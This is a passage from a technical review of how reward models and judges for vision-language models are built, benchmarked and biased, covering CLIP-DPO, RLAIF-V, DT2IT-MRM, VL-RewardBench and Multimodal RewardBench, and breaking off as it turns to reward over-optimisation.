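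The question about the metro train gives a text-only scorer more information. It mentions a bridge, a river and distant skyscrapers, so the scorer can mark down an answer that leaves out the river or puts it above the bridge. The scorer can also detect contradictions, rambling and speculation in the answer. But the rejected answer mentions boats that may be on the river, and the scorer can't tell from the text whether the image contains any. It can only judge such details by what is usual, and rivers usually have boats.

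Scoring from text alone becomes harmful when an image is unusual. Suppose the question is about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, but the motorcycle in the image has no rider. A text-only scorer may well prefer "the rider is a woman" to "nobody is riding it", because the first answers the question directly and the second seems to evade it. Training on that label would strengthen the model's reliance on language regularities, which causes many hallucinations.

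Even so, its labels can agree with the truth more often than chance. In the earlier example of a strong and a weak model, a scorer that only preferred the strong model's prose would pick the correct answer in 80% of the pairs where only one answer was right. But those labels would come entirely from the text-only shortcut, so they would do little to train the policy to use the image.

### CLIP as a scorer of answers

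CLIP does use the image. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and its developers trained them together so that an image and its caption produce vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector $u$ and the text vector $v$:

$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) used this score to build 750,000 preference pairs. They had small vision-language models write captions for images from existing training sets, and removed captions that scored below about 28 (apparently the cosine multiplied by 100). From the rest, they paired captions of similar length whose scores differed by more than about 2, and kept the pair with the widest gap for each image. About 50,000 of the pairs are questions with answers. For these, a language model wrote a right and a wrong answer from the captions, and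 CLIP filtered out poor examples but didn't choose the winner.

Before building the data, Ouali and colleagues tested whether CLIP could detect errors that a vision-language model misses. They took 1,000 good captions and had GPT-4 write three altered versions of each: one with an added object, one with a changed attribute and one with a changed relation, such as a dog sitting instead of standing. They kept only the altered captions to which LLaVA-1.5 assigned a higher probability than the originals, which left 61, 76 and 119 captions of the three types, respectively. CLIP ranked the original higher in 83% of the cases with an added object, but in only 59% of cases for the type it did worst on, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with at most 119 captions in a type.

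CLIP represents the whole caption as a single vector, which probably makes an extra ball easier to detect than a change in the dog's posture. Its training text was mostly short, so Ouali and colleagues removed long captions to keep the scores accurate. Synth-Align's answers, at around 100 words, would be a poor fit for CLIP.

One of the printed pairs suggests that small differences in wording can also decide the ranking. The chosen caption describes an Apple computer and a laptop on a desk, and the rejected one describes a laptop and a desktop computer on a desk. The two captions mean nearly the same thing, but the first has the visible advantage of naming the brand.

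CLIP takes little compute to run, since each caption needs only one pass through a fairly small network, but labels from a weak version can make a policy worse. Ouali and colleagues trained one small policy on labels from several CLIP models and tested it on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark where higher scores are better. The policy scored 81.4 before preference training and 85.3 after training on labels from their preferred CLIP model. With labels from an older and smaller model, ViT-L/14, it scored 79.8, lower than before training. The policy's own vision encoder is a version of ViT-L/14, and a scorer can't correct weaknesses it shares with the policy.

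### Scalar heads and written critiques

A vision-language model can score full-length answers because it takes the image, the question and the answer together as input. Developers adapt it for this in two main ways.

The simpler way is to give it a scalar head, the single-number output layer common in reward models. IXC-2.5-Reward, Skywork-VL Reward and BaseReward all work like this. Developers usually fit such a model to preference pairs by minimizing

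$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7, the gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and a loss of 0.47. Training widens the gap to reduce the loss. The loss is the DPO loss with the reward model's output in place of the log-ratios.

These models need a lot of data. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that BaseReward's training set has 2.8 million examples, and that its developers haven't released the model or all of the data. Pairs with images are scarcer than pairs of text answers, and *RoVRM* describes a visual reward model trained partly on text-only preferences to make up for this. Such a model has access to the image, but it learns some of its criteria for scoring answers from conversations without images.

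The other way is to keep the model's ability to write and train it to produce a critique before its verdict. LLaVA-Critic, UnifiedReward and R1-Reward work this way. Their training uses example critiques, reinforcement learning, or both, and some reason at length before they decide. MM-RLHF-Reward is a hybrid that writes a critique and then gives a numerical score, so the score depends heavily on the quality of the critique.

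Unlike a bare score, a critique lets a developer read why an answer lost, but it takes more computation to produce. A scalar head can score four answers with four passes through the network. A judge model that compares answers two at a time needs six comparisons, or twelve if it considers each pair in both orders, and it has to write every critique one token at a time. The developer's software must then extract the verdict from the text. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran R1-Reward, its output often fell into repetitive loops, and they could not extract a verdict for many examples.

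### RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim check

Both kinds of model judge the whole answer at once, which is difficult when one of its dozen statements is false. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) breaks the task into parts that an open model can handle.

The policy first writes several answers to the same question under the same conditions, with only the random seed changing between them. A language model then splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions. It turns each claim into a yes/no question, so that "the clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open vision-language model, the labeller, receives the image and this short question. Yu and colleagues record the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", and count a claim as rejected if "no" is more likely. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims:

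$$S = -\,n_{\text{rej}}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a station clock at 11:20 and two people on an empty platform. Answer A contains three claims: the clock reads around 11:20, two people are waiting, and a red train is arriving. It also calls the station charming, which is an opinion and drops out. Answer B makes the same claims except that it has three people waiting. The labeller might give these invented probabilities:

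| Question to the labeller | Claim appears in | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clock read around 11:20? | A and B | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Are two people waiting? | A | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Are three people waiting? | B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Is a red train arriving? | A and B | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Answer A has one rejected claim and scores −1, while answer B has two and scores −2. A becomes the chosen answer even though it invents a train, because the label only means that A has fewer errors than B. Training on this pair teaches the policy about the number of people but little about the train, because both answers include it.

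Counting also discards the labeller's confidence. A claim with "no" at 0.50 and "yes" at 0.49 lowers the score as much as one with "no" at 0.97. A wrong colour also lowers it as much as an invented train. Omissions are not penalised, so a third answer that said only "there is a clock" would score 0 and beat both of the others.

The labeller's mistakes further favour short answers, because each extra claim is another chance for it to reject something true. Yu and colleagues therefore drop pairs whose chosen answer is too short, until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differ by less than one word. This removes the overall bias towards short answers, though one answer in a pair can still be much longer than the other. They then keep at most two pairs per question.

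Splitting the answers into claims appears to help a great deal. Human evaluators judged the chosen answer at least as good as the other in 96.7% of the pairs made this way, compared with 66.7% when the same labeller gave each answer one overall score. Both figures include ties. The sample may have been as small as 30 pairs for each method, since 29 and 20 out of 30 give these percentages, but even then chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

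Yu and colleagues repeat the whole procedure four times, each time with 4,000 questions and new answers from the latest version of the policy. For LLaVA-1.5, with the much larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B as labeller, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight graphics cards, or about a minute and a half of one card's time per question. Training took six hours, so although labels from an open model are free, collecting the data took eight times as much computing as training.

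They also had a 12-billion-parameter model, OmniLMM, label its own answers, and report that it hallucinated much less after training on those labels. The short question helps a model catch its own errors by removing the surrounding text, which could have made a train seem likely when there was none. It can't help if the model misperceives the object every time, because the model would then probably confirm its error.

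### How DT2IT-MRM builds its training data

RLAIF-V produces data for training a policy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use some of the same ideas to train a better reward model, which has a scalar head and is based on Qwen3-VL-8B. They argue that existing preference sets tie quality to writing style, contain too many obvious contrasts, and often come from a grader that couldn't have answered the question itself.

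The process starts with questions that already have a reference answer. For each question, one model chosen at random from a pool of six writes all the candidates, so that style doesn't reveal which is better. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model from OpenAI, then grades the candidates together, using the reference answer. It writes its own answer, sets weights for six criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and gives each candidate a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted average is the candidate's listwise score.

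When the candidates are all good or all bad, there is little to compare. If all are bad, a randomly selected proprietary model writes a better answer using the reference. If all are good, the original model answers again from a version of the image with added noise, which tends to produce a worse answer in the same style. Using a proprietary model brings back some of the problem the method is meant to avoid, because a different model writes the chosen answer, but selecting that model at random reduces this problem.

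A grader that receives several answers together can favour one because of its position in the list. GPT-5.2 therefore also grades each answer alone, and a pair stays in the dataset only if the joint (listwise) and separate (pointwise) scores put its two answers in the same order. Suppose three answers get listwise scores of 8.1, 7.4 and 4.0 and pointwise scores of 7.2, 7.6 and 4.3. The two methods rank the first two answers differently, so that pair drops out, but both rank the third answer last, so its two pairs stay. In the real data, this test cut the number of pairs from 405,000 to 337,000, or by about 17%.

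The reference answer is the most valuable part of the design, because GPT-5.2 can check an answer against it without solving the problem itself. But needing a reference limits the method to questions that already have answers. The reference is also less helpful for long descriptions, where a candidate can mention many things that the reference leaves out.

Another 133,000 pairs come from people's choices between generated images. In the original data, annotators saw a text prompt and two images and picked the better one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues turn each choice into a question about both images, with "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse as the two answers, and shuffle the order of the images. This brings the starting set to 470,000 pairs, which they use to train a first reward model.

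They then add five public datasets, including VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and the human-labelled MM-RLHF, and clean them in three steps:

1. Several existing reward models vote on each pair. Among the pairs where the vote goes against the label, the half with the strongest opposition have their labels reversed.
2. The team's own reward model scores every pair, and pairs whose label it agrees with stay.
3. Several vision-language models judge the remaining pairs twice, with the answers in both orders. The majority decides the label, and ties drop out.

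The team then retrains the reward model on the enlarged set, uses it to clean the whole set again without the first step, and trains it once more. They run two rounds of this process, with three of the datasets in the first and two in the second, and end with 929,000 pairs. Adding all five datasets to the starting set without cleaning would have given 942,000 pairs. The final set is only 1.4% smaller, so most of the cleaning must consist of changing or confirming labels. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that the uncleaned data made their reward model less accurate overall, while the cleaned data made it more accurate.

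The second step is the weak point because it keeps a pair when the current reward model agrees with its label, then trains the next reward model on that pair. If the first model and the voting models all favour confident prose, a label that rewards it passes without further checks. The procedure also lets model judgements override human ones, since trained annotators labelled MM-RLHF. On the benchmark built from MM-RLHF, the reward model trained on the uncleaned data did better than the final one. This could be because the cleaning removed some sound human judgements, or because the cleaned data follow the annotators' habits less closely.

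### Where human judgement remains

None of these methods requires people to compare the answers that the policy trains on, but most use a scorer trained on earlier human comparisons.

| Scorer | Input | Source of its preference labels or ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Text | Human annotators, GPT-4 and others |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Image and text | Human annotators, and public data relabelled by GPT-4o |
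| DT2IT-MRM | Images and text | GPT-5.2, human choices between images, and cleaned public data |
| CLIP | Image and short text | None |
| OmniLMM in RLAIF-V | Image and yes/no question | None |

ArmoRM's 19 ratings come from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples. In the United States, 200 annotators rated the 35,000 examples from HelpSteer (6%), and GPT-4 rated the 240,000 from UltraFeedback (41%). Wijaya and colleagues had rejected GPT-4 as a labeller because it was expensive and prone to hallucination, but its judgements still reach their data through ArmoRM. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human feedback, so a preference in Synth-Align can trace back, through ArmoRM and GPT-4, to people who rated a chatbot's text years earlier. The ratings that ArmoRM learned from were also of text answers.

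Using human judgements to train a reward model, instead of to label each dataset directly, spreads their cost over every dataset the model scores, but makes the priorities behind them harder to change. Sun and colleagues could tell their crowdworkers to put honesty before helpfulness, whereas a developer who downloads a finished reward model gets its annotators' priorities and can change them only by retraining the model or, with one like ArmoRM, by adjusting the weights on its objectives.

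CLIP and OmniLMM are the exceptions. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of images with accompanying text, and RLAIF-V used a version of OmniLMM from before its own preference training. People shaped both models through the text and images they learned from, but did not supply preference labels. Developers can therefore make preference pairs without such labels by choosing a rule, which may be to prefer the caption closer to the image or the answer with fewer rejected claims. These rules work for faithfulness to an image, which can be checked. They can't rank two accurate answers by how useful they are, or decide whether a model should have answered a dangerous question at all.

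## Where reward models err and how the errors are measured

Researchers measure a scorer's errors with a reward benchmark, a set of answer pairs whose labels they have good reason to trust. The scorer ranks the two answers in each pair without access to the label. Its accuracy is the share of the $N$ pairs that it ranks correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\,\big]$$

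Each pair counts as 1 if the reward model gives the better answer the higher score and 0 if it doesn't, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are used, and the main benchmarks for vision-language models differ greatly in how their pairs are chosen.

### What the benchmarks contain

In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs that scorers get wrong. They had four small vision-language models judge pairs from five existing preference sets, including VLFeedback, POVID and RLAIF-V. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order. The researchers then checked by hand the 3,785 pairs that all four models misjudged, and removed those with wrong labels, poor images or answers that differed only in style. This left 932 pairs, so when several models disagree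 with a label, the pair itself is often flawed. Another 318 pairs cover reasoning problems, with labels that GPT-4o drafted and people verified. Of the 1,250 pairs in total, 749 test for hallucination.

This selection lowers the scores by design. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used as a filter, scored 28.3%, far below guessing, and GPT-4o scored 65.8%. On pairs drawn at random from the same sources, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%. GPT-4o's score therefore doesn't mean that it would get a third of the labels in a dataset wrong.

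The selection also weakens Li, Wei and colleagues' conclusion that perception is the judges' main problem. They report that judges erred on more than 67% of pairs about which objects an image contains, compared with 41.8% of reasoning pairs. But the reasoning pairs never went through the small-model filter, so they were probably easier.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a broad benchmark of 5,211 pairs of responses, covering general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. Three expert annotators judged each of 2,421 pairs, and the majority vote set the label. The labels for the other 2,790 pairs come from existing answer keys.

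For exam and maths questions, both answers in a pair come from the same model, which keeps differences in style small. The experts also read the working behind each correct result and threw out about 40% of these examples for flawed reasoning. A scorer that checked only the final result would have accepted those answers.

Later benchmarks cover more kinds of output. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, answers that mix text with images, and reasoning about images. The responses come from 23 models and agents. Only the reasoning task resembles the question answering discussed here, though the text-to-image task is relevant to choosing images for a synthetic dataset. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues) also covers audio.

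### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When Multimodal RewardBench appeared in February 2025, the best judge models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both scored 72.0%. In April 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reported higher scores for DT2IT-MRM, the reward model they had trained on debiased and cleaned pairs. They also used a small benchmark built from MM-RLHF:

| Scorer | VL-RewardBench (1,247 pairs) | Multimodal RewardBench (4,711 pairs) | MM-RLHF-RewardBench (170 pairs) | All pairs pooled |
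|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2% | 75.3% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1% | 74.4% | 65.9% | 73.9% |
| BaseReward | 82.2% | 72.8% | 91.8% | 75.2% |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

The 80.5% is calculated over all 6,128 pairs pooled together, 77% of which come from Multimodal RewardBench. Weighting the three benchmarks equally gives an average of 84.1%. BaseReward's lead on the smallest benchmark is four pairs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the model's published scores for the parts of VL-RewardBench don't match its published total.

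Progress on Multimodal RewardBench has been slower than the rise from 72.0% to 79.3% suggests. The public version leaves out 500 pairs on recognising hateful memes, which were hard for every judge. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 73.4% without them. The gain over 14 months is therefore about six points, and it is uneven. DT2IT-MRM ranks 87.0% of the maths pairs correctly but only 52.6% of the coding pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

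On VL-RewardBench the best score rose much further, from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 67.2% in 2024 to 83.5%. Part of that rise may come from training on data from the same sources as the benchmark. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained DT2IT-MRM on cleaned versions of four of the five preference sets that supplied VL-RewardBench's pairs. They removed overlapping examples, which matters because overlap can raise scores. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's pairs overlap with RLAIF-V's training data. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V ranked 80% of those pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen the data, and the advantage disappeared on the remaining pairs.

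Removing duplicates doesn't remove patterns specific to a dataset. In one comparison by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, a reward model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs scored 94.7% on the benchmark built from MM-RLHF but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench.

Newer models still have plenty of room for improvement. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts on 75% to 80% of pairs, while people agreed on more than 90%. The best reward model that Li, Fan and colleagues describe in October 2026 scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench and 73.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. It scored lower than DT2IT-MRM on both benchmarks, but it was trained without human preference labels.

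### Reward models that barely use the image

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar data has a specific cause in many reward models. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, traced much of it to text-only shortcuts. They added a scalar head to InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets. GPT-4V had labelled VLFeedback, POVID's rejected answers contained injected errors, and people had corrected a model's mistakes to make RLHF-V. Each reward model then ranked held-out pairs from all three:

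| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% on the dataset a model was trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID ranked every POVID pair correctly but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, and one trained on all 79,000 averaged 79.3%.

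When Li, Wen and colleagues then left images out of both training and testing, accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.2 points, to about 90%. When they removed images only for the test, it fell by 2.8 points. The reward models trained with images had still learned to rank answers almost entirely from the wording, much like ArmoRM, which can't take images.

POVID shows how this can happen. Adding a hallucination to a good answer often adds description that the question didn't ask for, so a reward model can learn to reject any answer with extra description. It can also learn to prefer shorter answers, because the chosen answer is the longer one in only 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, compared with 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Always preferring the shorter answer would be right for about two-thirds of POVID pairs but only about one-third of RLHF-V pairs, which may partly explain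 the 47.8%. Length is not the only cue, because the models without images lost only a little accuracy on test sets where the chosen answer was longer exactly as often as the rejected one.

To measure how much these cues matter on unfamiliar data, Li, Wen and colleagues used each text-only model to split every unfamiliar test set into pairs it ranked correctly and pairs it ranked incorrectly. They then compared the full model's accuracy on the two parts. For example, if the text-only model ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly, and the full model is right on 51 of those 60 (85%) and 18 of the other 40 (45%), the gap in accuracy is 40 percentage points. In the experiments, the gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

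Even a sound reward model would show some gap, because incoherent answers are worse whatever the image shows, and mislabelled pairs would count against both models. A gap of nearly 40 points is hard to explain that way, especially since the same models hardly needed the images on familiar data.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Balancing a dataset for every possible cue is impractical, since many cues are too subtle for people to notice. Li, Wen and colleagues instead change how much each pair counts during training. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. For each pair, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss of the copy with images and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss of the text-only copy. The pair's weight is

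$$\text{weight} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

and training multiplies $\mathcal{L}$ by it. A large text-only loss means that the wording points to the wrong answer or gives no clue, so the image is probably needed.

In one invented pair, the text-only copy gives the correct ranking a probability of 95% and the copy with images gives it 80%. The losses are 0.05 and 0.22, and the weight is about 0.19. In a second invented pair, the text-only copy gives the correct ranking 20% and the copy with images gives it 60%. The losses are 1.61 and 0.51, and the weight is about 0.76, four times as much. A mislabelled pair tends to mislead both copies, so its weight stays near one half.

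The method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, but lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also improved smaller reward models, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion. Training requires a second network, but developers can discard it afterwards, so scoring takes no extra compute.

Reweighting also helped when reward models were used to choose answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, a reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded the picks. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of mixed visual skills, the answers picked by the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V scored 39.9, compared with 43.4 without selection. Reweighting raised the score to 44.5. On LLaVA-Bench, another benchmark of open-ended questions, the ordinary reward model trained on POVID lowered the score from 73.3 to 69.6, and reweighting raised it only to 73.8.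 A reward model that relies on shortcuts can therefore produce worse results than no selection, even if its accuracy on familiar pairs is 87% or 100%.

### Length, style and position

Answer length can distort a benchmark as well as a dataset. Li, Fan and colleagues used the same recipe to train reward models from two sizes of Qwen3-VL, then tested them on the 508 pairs in Multimodal RewardBench that concern social bias. These pairs show a person and ask, for instance, whether the person is rich or poor. The right answer is "unclear", because appearance isn't enough to tell. The reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8%, and the one built on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%.

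Li, Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to length. In eight repeated runs of a simplified training set-up, the smaller model's scores fell as answers got longer (correlation −0.57), while the larger model's scores rose (+0.44). The smaller model again did much better on the bias pairs, though the gap narrowed (96.7% against 56.9%). The evidence for length is only correlational, because they didn't repeat the test with answers of equal length. Even so, an 81-point gap between models trained on the same data is poor evidence that only one of them understands social bias.

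The bias pairs also reverse the overall ranking. The smaller model leads 70.8% to 65.9% on the full public benchmark, but without these pairs the larger model leads about 71.6% to 67.3%.

A similar experiment shows the effect of style. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs in which a person had written the chosen caption and a vision-language model had written the rejected caption for the same image. Such pairs need no separate labelling, and the human caption is likely to be more accurate because people hallucinate less. The reward model scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. It had learned to tell human prose from model prose, which does not help when models wrote both answers. In all four tests where it picked one of 16 captions for an image, its picks mentioned absent objects more often than random picks did.

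Position bias can also inflate a judge model's score. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, R1-Reward's developers always put the chosen answer first in their own evaluation, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on VL-RewardBench, R1-Reward scored 50.8%. Part of the shortfall comes from verdicts they couldn't extract, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of position.

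Better evidence comes from DT2IT-MRM, which kept only the pairs that GPT-5.2 ranked the same way whether it graded the two answers together or separately. A reward model trained on those pairs scored 78.7% on the three benchmarks pooled, up from 76.9% with the larger set of pairs before the check. The check may have removed some pairs because GPT-5.2 was inconsistent for reasons unrelated to position. A reward model with a scalar head scores each answer alone, so it has no position bias when it labels answers.

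The usual precaution with judge models is to ask several times with the answers in random order and take the majority verdict. VL-RewardBench uses five votes. Going from one vote to seven raised GPT-4o's average over the benchmark's three categories from 60.3% to 62.7%, but going from one to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6. Voting removes random variation, including the effect of order, but it also makes a judge wrong more often on pairs it usually gets wrong, which can account for both results. If votes are independent, a majority of five is right 68% of the time on a pair where each vote has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time where each vote has a 40% chance.

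### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

Scorers are often used for best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model generates $N$ answers and the scorer picks one. Making a preference pair is nearly the same task, since the chosen answer in a set like Synth-Align is the best of four. Benchmark accuracy is therefore useful to people building such data only if it predicts how good these picks are.

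Li, Wei and colleagues found that judge models with higher accuracy on VL-RewardBench were also better at choosing among answers. They had two vision-language models write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with images, and six judge models choose among them. The correlation was 0.946 for one answering model and 0.914 for the other. When GPT-4o chose the answers, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues also report a strong correlation for Multimodal RewardBench 2.

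Li, Fan and colleagues reached a different conclusion with very small reward models. They passed the image, question and answer through Qwen3-VL, whose weights they left unchanged, and took the vectors that an intermediate layer produced for the words of the answer. The score is a weighted sum of the average vector $h$:

$$s = w^{\top} h$$

Only the weights $w$ need training, and the 2-billion-parameter model has just 2,048 of them. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer gave accuracy 5.8 points higher than the last layer. The researchers used Multimodal RewardBench to select the layer, so VL-RewardBench is the fairer test of the method.

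The training pairs need no judge because the chosen answer is an existing caption and the rejected one is usually an edited copy. For example, an edit might change "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Other edits shuffle and drop sentences, or replace the end of the caption with the end of another. A small share of the rejected captions belong to different images. Simple programs can make 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. Changing one word keeps the author, style and almost the same length, which avoids the failure of the reward model trained on human and model captions.

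Because only $w$ changes, the mathematics shows what such a model learns. Let $d$ be the average vector of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. With a standard penalty on large weights, the best $w$ satisfies

$$w^{*} = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*\top} d)\; d\,\big]$$

where $\beta$ scales the scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each pair pulls the weights in the direction of its own difference $d$, and it pulls harder if the model is still likely to rank it wrongly. Training on different edits therefore produces a different reward. The equation describes an idealised optimiser, not the one that Li, Fan and colleagues used, so they checked the prediction by experiment.

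Researchers sorted edited captions by how much each edit lowered the caption's CLIP score, then trained one reward model on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. On the five Multimodal RewardBench categories used for comparison, the large-drop model scored 59.7% and the small-drop model 60.3%, which is nearly the same. On VL-RewardBench's 749 hallucination pairs, the large-drop model scored 72.0% and the small-drop model 78.4%, a gap of about 48 pairs, which is more than chance would normally produce. The large-drop model did better on the reasoning pairs, with 63.4% against 56.8%, but there were only 317 of these, so the difference could be chance. The two models may differ simply because CLIP cuts off long captions, often before the edited word. Even so, Multimodal RewardBench did not show the clear difference that VL-RewardBench found on hallucination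 pairs.

#### Picking captions and answers

Li, Fan and colleagues next had 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL write 16 captions for each image. When the models took the most likely word at each step, an average of 37.1% of their captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image (the CHAIR-s measure). Always choosing the best of the 16 captions would have cut this to 7.7%, but the reward models trained on edits failed to pick out the better captions. The 8-billion-parameter reward model's picks were about as bad as random ones.

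The researchers also added edited copies of captions to the candidates. Every scorer ranked an original above its edited copy at least 93% of the time, which helps explain the earlier result. Spotting a spoiled copy is evidently much easier than telling which of 16 different captions is most accurate.

They then replaced the edits with the models' own mistakes. Automatic checks compared captions with lists of the objects in each image, and answers to exam and maths questions with the answer key. This gave 3,462 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt. Selecting captions with a reward model trained on these pairs lowered CHAIR-s by 5.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), about a sixth of the reduction a perfect selector would achieve. This reward model was the best of those tested at selecting captions, but it had the lowest accuracy on VL-RewardBench, at 61.5%,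 compared with 67.9% for the model it replaced.

The researchers used CHAIR both to label the captions and to measure the final result, which makes the improvement less impressive. CHAIR counts only a fixed list of everyday objects, and a caption can score well by mentioning fewer of them. When the researchers left one set of captioning prompts out of training, CHAIR-s on that set still fell by 4.1 points, so the reward model hadn't merely memorised its examples. They didn't test whether the selected captions were more accurate in other ways or equally informative.

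VL-RewardBench scores were also a poor guide to accuracy on a set of 500 hard questions about photographs. The 8-billion-parameter model was often confidently wrong on these questions, and taking its most frequent answer gave 66.8% accuracy. A reward model that scores 68.2% on VL-RewardBench picked correct answers 74.0% of the time. An untrained method, which picks the answer given the highest probability by a 2-billion-parameter model, reached 76.0%, although it scores only 56.9% on VL-RewardBench. On two established sets of exam and maths questions, taking the most frequent answer beat the trained reward model by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

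#### How both findings can hold

The two studies compared scorers over very different ranges. Li, Wei and colleagues used six judge models that varied widely in strength, so a generally stronger judge could do better in both tests. In the study by Li, Fan and colleagues, the reward models that disagreed with the benchmark's order were mostly within seven points of one another, and the choice of training pairs can easily outweigh such a small difference in accuracy. Six judges is also a small sample, and by the usual approximation a correlation of 0.914 is then compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99.

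The tasks differ too. Some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro, so the benchmark and the selection test partly measure the same skill. A strong judge can also solve an exam question and pick the answer that matches its own, which would help it on both tests. That method doesn't help it find the most faithful of 16 similar captions. A reward model with a few thousand trained weights doesn't solve the question before scoring.

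In an experiment by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, reward models with higher benchmark scores usually picked better answers, but not always. Three vision-language models each wrote four answers to every question, and different reward models were used to pick one. DT2IT-MRM, which had the highest benchmark scores, gave the best results with all three models on all three test sets. Skywork-VL Reward scores 7.3 points higher than IXC-2.5-Reward on VL-RewardBench, and it usually picked better answers. But with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MM-Vet, Skywork's picks scored 54.9 and IXC's scored 56.8, both below the model's 57.8 without selection.

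A large lead on a benchmark is a reasonable basis for shortlisting a reward model, but a small lead is weak evidence of which model will label a particular dataset best. Li, Fan and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on samples from the policy it will be used with. For a preference dataset, researchers could check a few hundred groups of candidate answers by hand and compare the reward model's picks with random ones. Wijaya and colleagues report no such check of ArmoRM's choice of answers.

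## Training on the pairs and over-optimising the reward

The harm from a reward model's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake and on how training uses the scores. Developers can score a fixed set of answers once, score new answers in every round of training, or score every answer the policy generates during training.

### Scoring once, in rounds or at every step

Wijaya and colleagues used ArmoRM once, to label Synth-Align's pairs, and then trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. The policy can learn ArmoRM's mistakes from the labels, but training can't steer it towards new ones, because nothing scores its answers during training.

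RLAIF-V labels new answers from the latest policy in each of its four rounds. This keeps the labels relevant to what the policy currently writes, but each round can also move the policy further towards whatever the labeller overrates.

Reinforcement learning needs a score at every step. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the policy writes several answers to a question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. *InternVL3.5* (2025), a technical report on a family of open vision-language models, describes a close relative of GRPO. In both, the strength and direction of the update depend on each answer's advantage, computed from the scores $r$ of the group:

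$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

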